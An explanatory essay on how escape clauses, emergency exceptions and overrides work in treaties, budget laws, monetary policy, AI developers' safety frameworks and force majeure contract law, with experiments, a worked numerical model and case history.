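# Escape clauses, emergency exceptions and overrides in binding commitments

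## What an escape clause is and what it consists of

An escape clause is a provision that lets a party depart from a commitment in stated circumstances while the commitment stays in force. Contracts, constitutions, treaties, budget laws and company policies all contain them. A trade treaty may let a government raise a tariff it promised to hold down if a surge of imports is ruining a domestic industry, and a balanced-budget law may let the treasury borrow after an earthquake. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) defines the treaty version as any provision that allows a country to suspend concessions it negotiated earlier "without violating or abrogating the terms of the agreement". A party that uses the clause properly has therefore not broken its commitment, and it must meet the original obligation again once the circumstances pass.

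Escape clauses are common in international law, though far from universal. *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (Koremenos 2016) found them in 19 percent of a sample of international agreements, and found provisions for withdrawing altogether in 70 percent. Only 13 agreements, about 6 percent, had no escape clause, no withdrawal clause and no limit on their duration.

An escape clause's trigger is the event or finding that must exist before a party may use the clause, and using it is called invocation. Much of the trouble with escape clauses comes from the question of who decides whether the trigger has occurred. If the party that benefits decides, lawyers call the clause self-judging.

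### Why people bind themselves in advance

The usual illustration of a binding commitment comes from book 12 of the *Odyssey*. The goddess Circe warns Ulysses about the Sirens, whose song draws sailors to their deaths. He wants to hear the song and survive, so on her advice he plugs his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and tells them to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. He makes the decision while calm and arranges not to be able to change it near the Sirens, where he would decide badly.

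Jon Elster, a philosopher and social theorist, discusses in *Ulysses Unbound* (2009) the view that constitutions do the same for a whole people, protecting it from unwise decisions that it can see coming. Spinoza drew the comparison early. The Persians worshipped their kings as gods, he wrote, and even so no king could repeal an established law. The analogy is loose, because people who write constitutions mostly bind others, their successors and opponents above all. (Ulysses did some of this too. The wax was for the crew.)

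Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast without an escape clause. He didn't need one because the danger was brief and Circe had described it exactly. But if the ship had caught fire while he was tied up, he would have struggled against the ropes for an excellent reason, and to the crew this would have looked just like the struggling he had told them to ignore. Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, a magazine essay adapted from a lecture on self-binding, puts the problem as a question for graduate students: how do the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust? An escape clause is an attempt to settle this in advance by specifying what counts as an emergency and who checks whether one has occurred.

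One could instead leave the matter to whoever is in charge at the time. That person knows more than whoever made the promise did, which is a good argument for discretion. But by then they usually have a stake in the answer, and people with a stake tend to judge evidence in the way that supports the conclusion they want, which psychologists call motivated reasoning.

Lawsuits offer a clean way to measure this bias. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) gave 98 business students the same 27 pages about a motorcycle accident, randomly assigned each to be plaintiff or defendant, and asked them to guess what a judge had awarded on the same file. The students earned a reward for guessing well, so they had no reason to exaggerate. Among pairs who received no further instructions, plaintiffs guessed about $21,800 more than defendants on average; the judge had awarded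 $30,560. In earlier experiments, warning people about the bias had changed nothing, because they expected to see it in their opponents and thought themselves immune. When students instead had to list the weaknesses of their own case, the gap fell below $5,000, and the share of pairs who failed to settle dropped from 35 percent to 4 percent.

The bias also sets in quickly. Spamann (2024) randomly assigned law students to sides in a mock Supreme Court argument. After 40 minutes or less with the case, more than half of those representing the petitioner predicted that the petitioner would win, compared with fewer than 20 percent of those on the other side. Moore and Loewenstein (2004), in *Self-Interest, Automaticity, and the Psychology of Conflict of Interest*, suggest that self-interest influences judgment first because it works automatically and often unconsciously, while professional duty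 takes deliberate thought. They borrow the psychologist Thomas Gilovich's formula that people ask "Can I believe it?" about a welcome conclusion and "Must I believe it?" about an unwelcome one.

The participants in these experiments were mostly students with a brief stake in an invented dispute. The results are good evidence that having a stake biases judgment, but weak evidence of how much it would bias a board of directors advised by lawyers. Experience probably does not remove the bias, since Babcock and colleagues cite earlier work in which seasoned trial attorneys and negotiators of teachers' contracts appeared to show it too. The experiments support a fairly modest conclusion about escape clauses, which is that a finding that the trigger has occurred deserves less trust when whoever makes it gains from it.

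### Five ways out of a commitment

People often use "escape clause" to mean any way out of a promise. Five of these ways are worth distinguishing because they leave the promise in different states.

- An exception for stated events suspends the commitment when a trigger occurs. In 2020 Brazil's government asked Congress to declare a "public calamity", which allowed it to miss its budget target until the end of the year.
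- An override provision gives a named body the power to set the commitment aside by following a procedure, whether or not anything in particular has happened. Section 33 of Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms lets a legislature pass a law that operates despite certain Charter rights, for up to five years at a time.
- A derogation is a declared, temporary suspension of some obligations under a treaty or law. A state in a public emergency may suspend freedom of assembly, for example, and notify the other parties to a human rights treaty that it has done so.
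- Withdrawal ends the commitment for the party that leaves. The United States quit UNESCO, the UN's cultural organization, in the 1980s and later rejoined.
- Amendment by the author replaces the commitment with a different one. Panama's budget law had an escape clause that would have let the deficit grow by 2 percent of GDP in 2020, but the National Assembly passed a new law with more room.

These categories sometimes overlap. Helfer's *Flexibility in International Agreements* treats derogation as a kind of escape, and both are temporary and leave the treaty in force. Withdrawal is more drastic but often easier in one respect, because most treaties that permit it require six or twelve months' notice but no reasons. A few, chiefly on arms control, require the departing state to explain itself, but these provisions are generally self-judging, meaning that the state itself decides whether its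 reasons meet the test.

Amendment is the easiest of the five to overlook. Changing a contract or a treaty normally takes the other side's consent, but a legislature bound by its own statute, or a company bound by its own published policy, can rewrite the text. A strict escape clause does little good if its author can more easily change the rule itself. The Brazilian and Panamanian cases come from *Fiscal Rules, Escape Clauses, and Large Shocks*, an International Monetary Fund staff note by Gbohoui and Medas on the first months of the pandemic, which also describes a similar move in Peru. The government there had an escape clause that set conditions on the path back to the rule, but it suspended the rule for two years by legislative decree instead.

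### The parts of a clause

A commitment with no exception is often weaker than it looks, because a party will break or drop it when it fits a new situation badly enough. A loose exception doesn't bind the party either, who can claim it whenever the promise becomes inconvenient. Helfer describes this as the main design problem for treaty negotiators: exits that are too easy invite self-serving use, while exits that are too onerous either prevent agreement or lead to widespread violations when compliance becomes unexpectedly burdensome.

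In a hypothetical case, a laboratory promises not to release an AI model until it has passed an outside security test, which takes six weeks. In the second week, criminals start exploiting a flaw in hospital software, and the new model is the best available tool for finding and repairing it. The laboratory must either withhold a tool that hospitals badly need or publicly break its promise. It therefore adds the words "except in exceptional circumstances" to the promise. When its next model is ready, the laboratory uses this exception to release it before it has passed the test, because the company has had a bad quarter.

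A usable clause has to say a good deal more:

| Part | What it settles | The laboratory's version |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The event or finding that must exist | A national cybersecurity agency has declared an attack on hospitals that the model can help stop |
| Decision-maker | Who finds that the trigger has occurred | The board's safety committee |
| Votes needed | How many of them must agree | Four of five |
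| Scope | Which obligations lapse, and for whom | Access for hospital security teams only; all other safeguards stay |
| Duration | When the exception ends | After 30 days |
| Waiting period | How long after the announcement the party may act | 24 hours |
| Outside approval | Who else must agree | The testing firm, in writing |
| Price of use | What invocation costs | The laboratory publishes its reasons and gives up all revenue from the early access |
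| Return to the rule | How the commitment resumes | Access ends on day 30 unless the model has passed the test |

Some of these parts have their own names. The trigger in a commercial contract is often force majeure, an event outside a party's control that excuses it from performing. A sunset is the date on which an exception ends unless someone renews it. Outside sign-off means approval by a body that does not gain from the departure, and the testing firm qualifies only if the laboratory cannot punish it for refusing. In constitutions, the exception gives the government emergency powers. The choice of decision-maker matters most there, because the government that declares the emergency may also gain the powers.

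Gbohoui and Medas give a shorter list for budget rules: a limited and clearly defined set of events, the authority to activate the clause, a timeline and procedure for returning to the rule, an effective control mechanism, and good communication. They recommend that the trigger be an event outside the government's control, defined numerically where possible. Drafters could most easily forget the return to the rule, but some budget laws handle it carefully. In Switzerland, extraordinary deficits go into a separate account, which the government must bring back to zero over the next six years by running surpluses.

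How well each part works depends on the others. A vague trigger is less dangerous if an outsider has to confirm it. Gbohoui and Medas argue that verification by an independent budget watchdog allows a more flexible clause without a loss of credibility. A waiting period gives critics time to object, but the attacks on the hospitals would continue during it, so the invented laboratory waits only a day. A four-fifths vote adds little protection if the chief executive can replace the committee, and the laboratory can avoid all nine parts if it is free to post a new version of its policy that evening.

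### Safety frameworks and if-then commitments

AI developers make promises of this kind in safety frameworks, which are published policies on which dangerous capabilities require which safeguards. These frameworks are typically built from if-then commitments. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, described it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if necessary to ensure this. In Karnofsky's main example, the capability is advising a novice well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing a weapon of mass destruction. The safeguards are release methods that reliably prevent users from getting such advice, and security strong enough that terrorists are highly unlikely to steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. If-then commitments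 are attractive because people who disagree about how soon such a model will exist can still agree on what to do if it does.

The first frontier AI safety policy appeared in September 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, covers twelve of these policies. Nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development. All twelve allow the developer to revise them, and at least one developer has revised a central promise. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development when safety measures are inadequate, citing collective action problems, according to the updated text of *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

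Outsiders have little evidence for judging whether companies keep these promises. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that external assessments of compliance remain limited, partly because no standardized audits exist. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the newer frameworks are more complete but sometimes lack independent audits and clear decision authority. Frameworks with these gaps only partly fill the table's entries for outside approval and decision-maker.

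Karnofsky's primer also suggests that a developer might reserve the right to stop complying if someone who has made no such promise is close to building a more capable model. This is a competitor exception, an escape clause triggered by what a rival does or fails to do, and it has no real counterpart in the story of Ulysses. Developers can defend it by pointing to marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists. If a rival's unprotected model already offers a dangerous capability, a second model with the same capability may add little danger.

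## When an exception strengthens a commitment, and what using it should cost

If a promise includes an exception, someone may use it when they shouldn't. Economists have worked out formal conditions under which the exception is still worth having. Most of these depend on how often departing from the promise is the better course, and on how much the person deciding gains from departing even when it isn't. Several economists also recommend a penalty for each use.

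### Central banks and the costly override

Much of this work started from monetary policy. A government wants low inflation but also wants more employment than the economy normally provides. If workers agreed to their wages expecting stable prices, a burst of inflation makes their labour cheaper and firms hire more people. Workers understand this, so they ask for higher wages in advance, and the country ends up with more inflation and no more jobs. A binding promise of stable prices removes this problem, but it also stops the government from responding to a recession that nobody foresaw.

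Flood and Isard (1989), in *Monetary Policy Strategies*, proposed that policymakers follow a simple rule that anyone can verify but keep some discretion for unusual shocks. They argued against a more elaborate rule because policymakers cannot specify in advance the right response to a kind of shock they have seldom met, and waiting until they have learned enough to do so is harmful.

The difficulty is confining that discretion to exceptional times. *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (Lohmann 1992) models a government that appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, but keeps the power to dismiss the banker at a cost to itself. When a shock is small, dismissal isn't worth the cost, so the banker can hold firm. The banker gives way when a shock is extreme, because the government would otherwise dismiss them. The cost of using this override separates severe cases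 from mild ones without anyone having to define "severe".

Britain's arrangement defines the conditions for an override loosely. The Treasury may instruct the Bank of England on monetary policy for a limited time in "extreme economic circumstances". Lohmann's scheme requires more precision, because the government has to choose both the banker's preferences and the cost of dismissal, and no government can measure a candidate's dislike of inflation so finely.

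### A worked example

Suppose an organisation has promised not to do something. From time to time a situation arises whose seriousness, *s*, is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Departing from the promise is worth *s* − 0.8 to everyone affected, so it does good only when *s* is above 0.8, which happens in a fifth of these situations.

The decision-maker also gains 0.5 privately by departing (a bonus, say), and therefore wants to depart whenever *s* − 0.8 + 0.5 is positive, that is, when *s* is above 0.3. The example leaves this private gain out of the total, as though someone else lost the same amount.

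A rigid promise yields 0, because nobody ever departs. Free discretion yields the average of *s* − 0.8 over all the situations in which the decision-maker departs:

∫ (*s* − 0.8) d*s* from 0.3 to 1 = ½(0.2² − 0.5²) = −0.105

So an exception that the decision-maker may use at will is worse than no exception. If the decision-maker must bear a burden *p* for each use, the threshold rises to 0.3 + *p*. If that burden is a payment to someone else, nothing is lost overall, and the average value is ½(0.2² − (0.5 − *p*)²) for any *p* up to 0.7. If it is a pure loss, such as a pointless delay, the average value falls by the average amount lost.

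| Arrangement | Decision-maker departs when *s* is above | Average value, price goes to someone else | Average value, price is a pure loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid promise | never | 0 | 0 |
| Free discretion | 0.3 | −0.105 | −0.105 |
| Price of 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.025 | −0.125 |
| Price of 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.12 |
| Price of 0.5 | 0.8 | +0.02 | −0.08 |
| Price of 0.6 | 0.9 | +0.015 | −0.045 |
| Price of 0.7 or more | never | 0 | 0 |

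A price of 0.5 works best because it exactly cancels the private gain, so the decision-maker departs when departing does good and at no other time. Any price below 0.3 leaves the organisation worse off than if it had no exception at all. Overcharging is a much safer mistake here than undercharging, since the worst that an excessive price can do is turn the exception back into a rigid promise. (This assumes that the rigid promise would hold, which is doubtful for treaties.)

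The results are worse in the last column, where nobody receives the price. At a price of 0.5, the decision-maker departs a fifth of the time and so loses 0.1 on average, which is five times the gain of 0.02. With these numbers, no wasted price makes the exception worth having, and a small one does more harm than free discretion because it deters few bad departures and burdens all the rest. Paperwork and delay can discourage people from using an exception, but they are also wasted prices, so they need some further justification, such as giving a reviewer time to look.

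That reviewer could replace the price. Suppose using the exception is free and the reviewer approves every justified request. Justified departures add 0.02 on average, and the unjustified ones, with *s* between 0.3 and 0.8, would subtract 0.125 if none were blocked. The reviewer must therefore block more than 84 percent of unjustified requests for the exception to beat a rigid promise. If the reviewer also turns down half of the justified requests, the threshold rises to 92 percent. Both figures assume the reviewer misses mild and flagrant cases equally often. If the reviewer instead reliably catches the worst cases and approves every justified request, the exception breaks even when only 60 percent of unjustified requests are blocked.

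These results depend heavily on the size of the private gain. If it were 0.1 instead of 0.5, free discretion would yield +0.015, most of what a perfect clause could achieve, and a penalty for using the clause would hardly be worth adding. Discretion beats the rigid promise as long as the private gain stays below 0.2. A fairly honest decision-maker with a small stake therefore needs little more than permission to make exceptions, and elaborate clauses are useful when the private gain is large.

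### When nobody can check the emergency

The example treats departure as all or nothing, but many commitments concern an amount, such as how much to save or spend. For these, a limit may work better than an exception. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) studies a person who will later want to spend too much, but who will also know more by then about how much they need to spend.

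The basic model has two periods. Before the first, the person judges outcomes by θ*U*(*c*) + *W*(*k*), where *c* is spending in the first period, *k* is what remains for the second, and θ measures how urgent present needs turn out to be. Once the first period begins, the person maximises θ*U*(*c*) + β*W*(*k*) instead, with β below 1, and so gives the future too little weight. Only the person knows θ. If an outsider could verify it, the two could write a contract that prevents overspending by setting a different limit for each level of need.

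Without an outsider, the person can only choose in advance which options to remove. Amador and colleagues found that the best choice always includes a minimum level of savings, above which the person decides freely. Someone with moderate needs and a weakness for spending behaves just like a more disciplined person with greater needs, so an observer couldn't tell them apart and would have to allow the spending. But a tempted person whose needs are already near the top of the range wants to spend more than any possible need could justify. Leaving them free to do so has no value, so the minimum prevents it.

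In their simplest case, the floor removes freedom of choice once need reaches the level θ* that satisfies θ* = β × (the average need among all cases at or above θ*). Suppose needs are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5. The floor then binds in the most urgent 27 percent of cases when β is 0.9, and in the most urgent half when β is 0.8, because a lower β means stronger temptation, which calls for a higher floor.

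A simple floor is the best scheme only if the density of needs (how common each level is) doesn't fall too steeply below θ*. The exact condition is that (1 − β)θ*f*(θ) + *F*(θ) must increase with θ over that range, where *f* is the density and *F* is the share of cases at or below θ. When the condition fails, the best scheme is more complicated and may, for instance, remove some options in the middle of the range. The condition holds for many ordinary distributions, and for practically all of them when temptation is mild.

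This result seems to conflict with Lohmann's. Her government gets its way in the most extreme cases, while the saver loses all freedom in them. But Lohmann's government incurs a penalty for using its power, whereas the saver would incur none and nobody can check the claim of need, so an emergency exception would be open to whoever is most tempted. Amador and colleagues also assume that needs have an upper limit. With no limit, and extreme needs common enough, complete freedom can be best, so a drafter who expects rare but enormous emergencies should be wary of an absolute floor.

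Ambrus and Egorov's *Comment on “Commitment vs. Flexibility”* later corrected two of the original paper's results. It showed that the best arrangement can include a pure loss, even for the people with the most urgent needs, which the original paper had ruled out. Imposing a pure loss is therefore not always a mistake, although it is in the worked example above.

Amador and colleagues suggest that the same mathematics applies to a government that knows more than its citizens about the value of public services and wants to spend more than they do. Their floor on savings then becomes a cap on spending. The analogy is reasonable for a safety budget or a minimum testing period. It is weaker for a promise not to do one particular thing, because there is no amount to limit.

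### A price that keeps parties in

An excessive penalty for using the exception did no harm in the worked example, but Rosendorff and Milner show why it can do harm among states, where no court can hold a party to a treaty it wants to leave. In their model, two countries promise each other low trade barriers. In each period, domestic firms press both governments to raise their barriers, and neither government can predict how strong the pressure will be. A government can keep the promise, use the escape clause and accept a penalty, or cheat. If it cheats, cooperation ends for good.

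When the gain from raising trade barriers is smaller than the penalty, the government keeps its promise. When the gain is larger, the government pays the penalty and returns to cooperation in the next period, provided the penalty is below the critical level at which paying and leaving the agreement are equally attractive. Above that level, no government pays, and the agreement collapses in the first period of severe pressure. A low penalty avoids the collapse, but governments then use the escape clause so often that the treaty secures little free trade. The best penalty lies between these two extremes, and two identical countries would agree on it in advance.

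One advantage is that no outside body has to enforce the penalty. A government accepts it because doing so visibly shows its partners that it intends to stay in the agreement, and an institution such as the World Trade Organization (WTO) only has to report whether it has done so. Rosendorff and Milner add that the clause makes an agreement easier to reach, since neither side has to bargain as though the terms will last forever.

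The model assumes two identical countries and a partner who can punish cheating. The paper acknowledges that if the countries were unequal, one whose government gives in easily to lobbies would want a lower penalty than one whose government can resist them. The party most likely to abuse the exception will therefore argue for a low penalty. A company that writes its own policy, however, can set the penalty without bargaining with anyone, and no partner will automatically retaliate if it abandons the policy.

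### An exit that brings on the crisis

Even the right penalty for using an exception can fail if other people act on their guesses about whether someone will use the exception. Obstfeld's 1991 working paper *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses*, published as an article in 1997, examines a government that has fixed its exchange rate but may devalue if it accepts a political penalty.

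Workers settle their wages one period ahead. If they expect the exchange rate to hold, they ask for moderate wages, and the government can keep the rate through most economic shocks without much unemployment. If they expect a devaluation, they ask for higher wages, so the same shocks cause more unemployment and the government devalues in circumstances where it would otherwise have held the rate. Either expectation can therefore prove correct under the same escape clause, with the same penalty for using it.

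In one of Obstfeld's numerical examples, the government cares a great deal about employment and the economy falls well short of its employment target. The clause is supposed to produce a devaluation in 13.5 percent of periods, but the same penalty also supports a second outcome in which the government devalues in 44.6 percent of them. Obstfeld compares outcomes by how much more variable economic shocks would have to become before a perfectly committed government did equally badly: 190 percent for the intended outcome, 216 percent for an exchange rate that can never change, and 265 percent for the second outcome. The clause therefore improves on a rigid exchange rate only if people expect the government to use it sparingly.

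If the government is less eager to accommodate and the shortfall in employment is smaller, only one outcome is possible, and the clause does better than both alternatives. This hazard therefore affects parties under strong temptation, which are also the ones that most need a commitment. Obstfeld says the penalty must fall on the policymaker rather than on society, and suggests cutting the policymaker's salary and returning the money to the government's budget. A penalty that everyone shares would not make the policymaker's choices match the best rule.

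Britain and Italy left the Exchange Rate Mechanism, a system of nearly fixed European exchange rates, in 1992. Rosendorff and Milner blame the system's growing intolerance of adjustments, which fits their argument that an exception can become too hard to use. On Obstfeld's account, the possibility of leaving could have added to the expectation that a country would leave. The first explanation implies that leaving should be easier, and the second that it should be harder. The two departures alone don't show which is right.

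Organisations can get into a similar loop. Suppose the engineers at a company expect management to waive a safety test whenever a deadline is close. They don't prepare for the test, so by the deadline the company really does face a disastrous delay unless management waives the test. The loop depends on people committing themselves early based on a guess, as many people in a large project do.

### What states have actually paid

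The best-documented case is Article XIX of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the treaty that governed world trade before the WTO and remains part of WTO law. A country that used it to shield an industry from "serious injury" by imports had to negotiate compensation with the exporters it hurt, typically by lowering another trade barrier, or accept equivalent retaliation. Compensation is a transfer, like the one that works in the example above. Retaliation is closer to a pure loss because it damages trade in both directions.

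Governments mostly used less demanding alternatives to Article XIX. Rosendorff and Milner count 150 uses of Article XIX between 1950 and 1994, against more than two thousand uses of antidumping rules since 1970. Antidumping duties are extra tariffs on goods that a foreign firm allegedly sells at unfairly low prices, and the country imposing them owes no compensation. Bown (2002) reports that from 1987 to 1994 governments took 18 measures under Article XIX and imposed over 700 definitive antidumping measures. Some importing countries also pressed exporters to limit their own sales "voluntarily", and exporters often accepted because scarcity raised the price of what they still sold.

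These counts are consistent with governments using a clause less when its use carries heavier consequences, but they don't isolate that effect, because Article XIX also demanded stronger proof of injury than the alternatives did. The figures show quite clearly that governments avoid a demanding clause when they have an easier alternative, as some did with their budget laws in 2020.

Negotiators tried to correct the balance when they created the WTO in the 1990s. They banned voluntary export limits and reduced the penalty for using the escape clause by ruling out retaliation for the first three years. The WTO's Agreement on Safeguards also limited measures to four years, or eight with an extension. But according to *The commitment/flexibility tradeoff in trade agreements*, WTO dispute rulings overturned many safeguard measures, so the clause has not worked well as an outlet for protectionist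 pressure. The risk of losing a case had become another deterrent to using the clause, and governments could not easily predict it.

The same work describes how smaller countries get flexibility another way. They promise a maximum tariff far above the one they charge, so they can raise tariffs without using an exception. A party that finds the exceptions too burdensome to use may respond by promising less.

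Under the gold standard, a government promised to exchange its currency for a fixed quantity of gold. Britain suspended the promise in 1797, during its wars with revolutionary France, and restored it in 1821 at the old rate. The United States suspended gold payments during the Civil War and resumed them in 1879, also at the prewar rate. In their 1995 essay *The Gold Standard as a Rule*, Michael Bordo and Finn Kydland interpret this as a rule with an escape clause, which carried the unwritten condition that the government later return to the old rate. In their account, investors would lend to a government at war because they expected it to restore the value of its money afterwards.

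That expectation was reasonable because a major war is hard to fake, everyone can see when it has ended, and the old rate left no room for argument about what a full return meant. But the return was painful, because prices that had risen during the war had to come down again. Britain went back to its prewar rate once more in 1925, after the First World War, and gave up gold for good in 1931. The burden fell largely on debtors and on workers who lost their jobs, and much less on the ministers who had suspended the promise. By Obstfeld's standard it fell on the wrong people, even if the return did reassure lenders.

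### Whether exceptions lead people to promise more

A central argument for exceptions is that parties will accept stricter commitments if they know they can escape in an emergency. Kucik and Reinhardt (2008) tested this in *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?* by comparing states that had an antidumping mechanism in their domestic law, and could therefore use the main exit from WTO commitments, with states that did not. Because a government planning to open its markets may set up the mechanism for that very reason, they modelled that choice and corrected for it. States with the mechanism were still significantly more likely to join the WTO, accepted tighter limits on their tariffs, and charged lower tariffs in practice.

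This is the most direct evidence for the claim, but it rests on a statistical correction that nobody can check by experiment. Other findings are less favourable. In India, the products whose tariffs fell most in the reforms of the 1990s later attracted more antidumping and safeguard measures, as if the government were reversing part of the tariff cuts. VoxEU's *Trade policy commitments and contingency measures*, a column on the WTO's 2009 review of the subject, concluded that it is hard to show empirically that flexibility allows deeper commitments. Governments do use these measures more in bad times, as the theory predicts. Antidumping investigations rose 28 percent in 2008 as the world economy contracted, though they stayed well below their 2001 level.

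Antidumping is the exit that places little burden on the states that use it. Kucik and Reinhardt's result supports the idea that states will promise more when they have a way out, but it doesn't show how heavy the burden of using one should be. The result also concerns states that receive commitments from others in return, and a company that publishes a safety policy on its own may get nothing comparable.

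Experiments with individuals offer more direct evidence on how large the penalty for using an exception should be. In a 2020 study, Beshears and colleagues let people divide money between an ordinary account and one that restricted early withdrawals. The restriction was randomly assigned as a 10 percent penalty, a 20 percent penalty or a complete ban. When both accounts paid the same interest, people put more money into the restricted account the stricter it was. This pattern flattened when the restricted account paid more interest, which suggests that many participants wanted the higher return and had little interest in commitment.

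The account without an exception attracted the most money, which shows that some people want to bind themselves firmly. It is weak evidence against exceptions in an organisation's only commitment, though, because participants could keep whatever they thought they might need in the ordinary account. An organisation that promises never to release an untested product has no equivalent of that account.

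In the experiments in *The Benefits of Emergency Reserves* (2017), Sharif and Shu gave some people a demanding personal goal and a small reserve of days they could skip in an emergency. People preferred this to goals without a reserve, and they persisted longer than people with an equally demanding goal and no reserve, or with an easier goal. They were reluctant to use the reserve for anything short of an emergency, so they saved it and kept going.

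An organisation can easily allow itself two exceptions a year, but it is much less clear that it can copy a person's reluctance to use them. A person who uses up a skip day feels the loss, whereas a manager who uses up the company's second exception may have moved to another job before anyone needs a third. If the company also pays a fine each time it uses an exception, the shareholders bear the cost, and the executive who made the decision may still collect a bonus for meeting the deadline. The fine has to reduce that bonus if it is to correct the executive's decision.

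## Which events count: force majeure in contracts

A company that properly invokes a force majeure clause can usually stop performing without paying damages. Because invoking the clause is usually free, contract law discourages weak claims with a narrow trigger and a judge or arbitrator who can check afterwards whether the triggering event occurred. The company initially decides for itself whether the clause applies, but has to prove its case if the other side sues.

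Sellers can have a strong incentive to declare force majeure when the market price rises above the contract price. *Paper Versus Physical* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, describes the oil market after war disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. In early October 2026, oil available for prompt loading cost around $154 a barrel, roughly $45 more than the futures price. A seller bound to deliver at a price linked to futures could declare force majeure, sell the same oil elsewhere and keep the difference. A buyer can't easily distinguish this from a case where the war made delivery impossible. WilmerHale raises this only as a possibility for oil, but during the 2022 gas crisis some sellers of liquefied natural gas failed to deliver contracted cargoes and reportedly sold them at spot prices.

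### The steps of a claim

The International Chamber of Commerce publishes a model clause that businesses can copy into their contracts, ICC *Force Majeure and Hardship Clauses* (2020). A party using it must show that an event prevented or impeded its performance, and must prove three things:

- the event was beyond its reasonable control;
- it could not reasonably have foreseen the event when it signed the contract;
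- it could not reasonably have avoided or overcome the effects.

The clause also lists events such as war, embargoes, government orders, epidemics and natural disasters. If one of these occurs, the other side has to prove that the event was controllable or foreseeable, but the affected party must prove that it could not have avoided or overcome the effects.

A party claiming force majeure must take all reasonable measures to limit the event's effects and notify the other party without delay. If it gives notice promptly, it is excused from the moment the event stopped it from performing, but if the notice is late, it is excused only from the day the notice arrives. A party therefore gains little by waiting to claim force majeure until it is accused of breach.

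A successful claim normally suspends the contract. When the obstacle ends, the affected party must tell the other party and resume performance. Unless the parties agree otherwise, either may terminate the contract if the obstacle lasts more than 120 days.

Clyde & Co's *Prevention of Shipment and Extension of Shipment clauses in GAFTA contracts* (2026) describes a July 2026 English ruling concerning 60,000 tonnes of Ukrainian corn. Ships collecting the corn needed a wartime inspection that involved Russian officials, who stopped inspecting in May 2023. Inspections had halted 14 times in 288 days, but only this stoppage, at 11 days, lasted longer than two. The judge held that an event is "unforeseeable" if it is so unlikely that a business could disregard it, even if it is not inconceivable. A stoppage of this length could qualify even though short ones were routine.

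The seller could still lose, because the contract required notice within seven days and the seller gave it nine days after inspections stopped. The judge ruled that late notice defeats the claim even if the delay harmed nobody, and sent the case back to the arbitrators to decide when the event had begun. That is hard to decide because nobody could have known on the first day that this stoppage would be unusual.

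### Rules that apply without a clause

English law recognises force majeure only if the contract provides for it. Otherwise a party must rely on frustration, a doctrine usually traced to *Taylor v Caldwell* (1863). In that case, a music hall burned down before the concerts it had been hired for, and the court released both sides. Frustration applies when an event that is neither party's fault makes performance radically different from what they agreed. It ends the contract automatically and cannot merely pause it.

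In American law, section 2-615 of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC) can excuse sellers of goods from performing a contract. The section, published by the New York State Senate as *Excuse by Failure of Presupposed Conditions*, applies when a basic assumption of the contract was that an event would not happen, and the event makes performance impracticable, a lower standard than impossible.

In international sales, either the buyer or the seller can claim an exemption under Article 79 of the United Nations sales convention (CISG). The digest of cases by UNCITRAL (2016), the UN's trade law commission, lists five cases in which sellers won an exemption and at least 27 in which they lost. Buyers won four and lost at least 14. These figures show that the defence is hard to win, but not how often claims are justified, because parties probably settle many of the clear cases.

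The UNIDROIT Principles, a set of model rules for international contracts, also cover hardship, where a contract has become far more burdensome than anyone expected. The ICC notes that the Principles allow a judge to adapt the contract in such cases.

| Rule | What must happen | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Frustration (English law) | Performance becomes radically different through neither party's fault | The contract ends automatically |
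| UCC 2-615 (US sales of goods) | A basic assumption fails and performance becomes impracticable | The seller may deliver late or in part |
| CISG Article 79 (international sales) | An obstacle beyond the party's control, which it could not reasonably have expected, avoided or overcome | No damages while the obstacle lasts; the other side keeps its other rights |
| UNIDROIT Principles, on hardship | Events upset the balance of the contract | Renegotiation, then a judge may adapt or end the contract |
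| ICC model clause | The three conditions above, with prompt notice | Suspension, with a right to terminate after 120 days |

### Why a higher cost rarely counts

People sign fixed-price contracts partly to settle who bears a change in price. If sellers could leave when costs rose and keep the profit when costs fell, buyers would get little from the bargain. Under the official comments on section 2-615, printed in the D.C. Code, a rise or collapse in the market is therefore not an excuse in itself. In *Maple Farms, Inc. v. City School District*, as summarised by Lexplug, a New York court refused to excuse a milk supplier whose costs had risen by 23 percent. UNCITRAL reports a case under the CISG in which the seller lost even though the market price of the goods had tripled.

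A price rise is also a poor trigger because it makes a seller want to get out of the contract. If it counted, the clause would release sellers when they were most tempted to leave, even if they could still perform.

The cause of a cost increase can affect whether it excuses a party from performing. The D.C. Code comments accept a severe shortage caused by war, an embargo or a local crop failure, if it sharply raises costs or cuts off supplies. Belgium's highest court has indicated that economic hardship can qualify under the CISG if it was unforeseeable and imposes an extraordinary and disproportionate burden. Parties who want more protection can adopt the ICC's separate hardship clause, which obliges them to renegotiate when performance becomes "excessively onerous". If the talks fail, one version lets the burdened party terminate, while others send the matter to a judge or arbitrator.

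American courts have mostly treated tariffs as another change in cost. Morgan Lewis' *Tariff-Related Commercial Litigation* (2025) discusses four rulings from 2014 to 2022. In one, the solar panel maker Kyocera had agreed to buy polysilicon at fixed prices for ten years. It argued that Chinese subsidies and American tariffs had wrecked the market. The Michigan court ruled that no government act had directly stopped Kyocera from performing. In another, an importer had signed its shipping contract when some of the tariffs were already in force, and had kept shipping after they took effect.

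A company that unloaded ships did better, because a newly privatised port had imposed fees that neither side expected and that would have made the contract loss-making. But the court only refused to dismiss the case at an early stage, and the company said its customer had promised to cover the fees.

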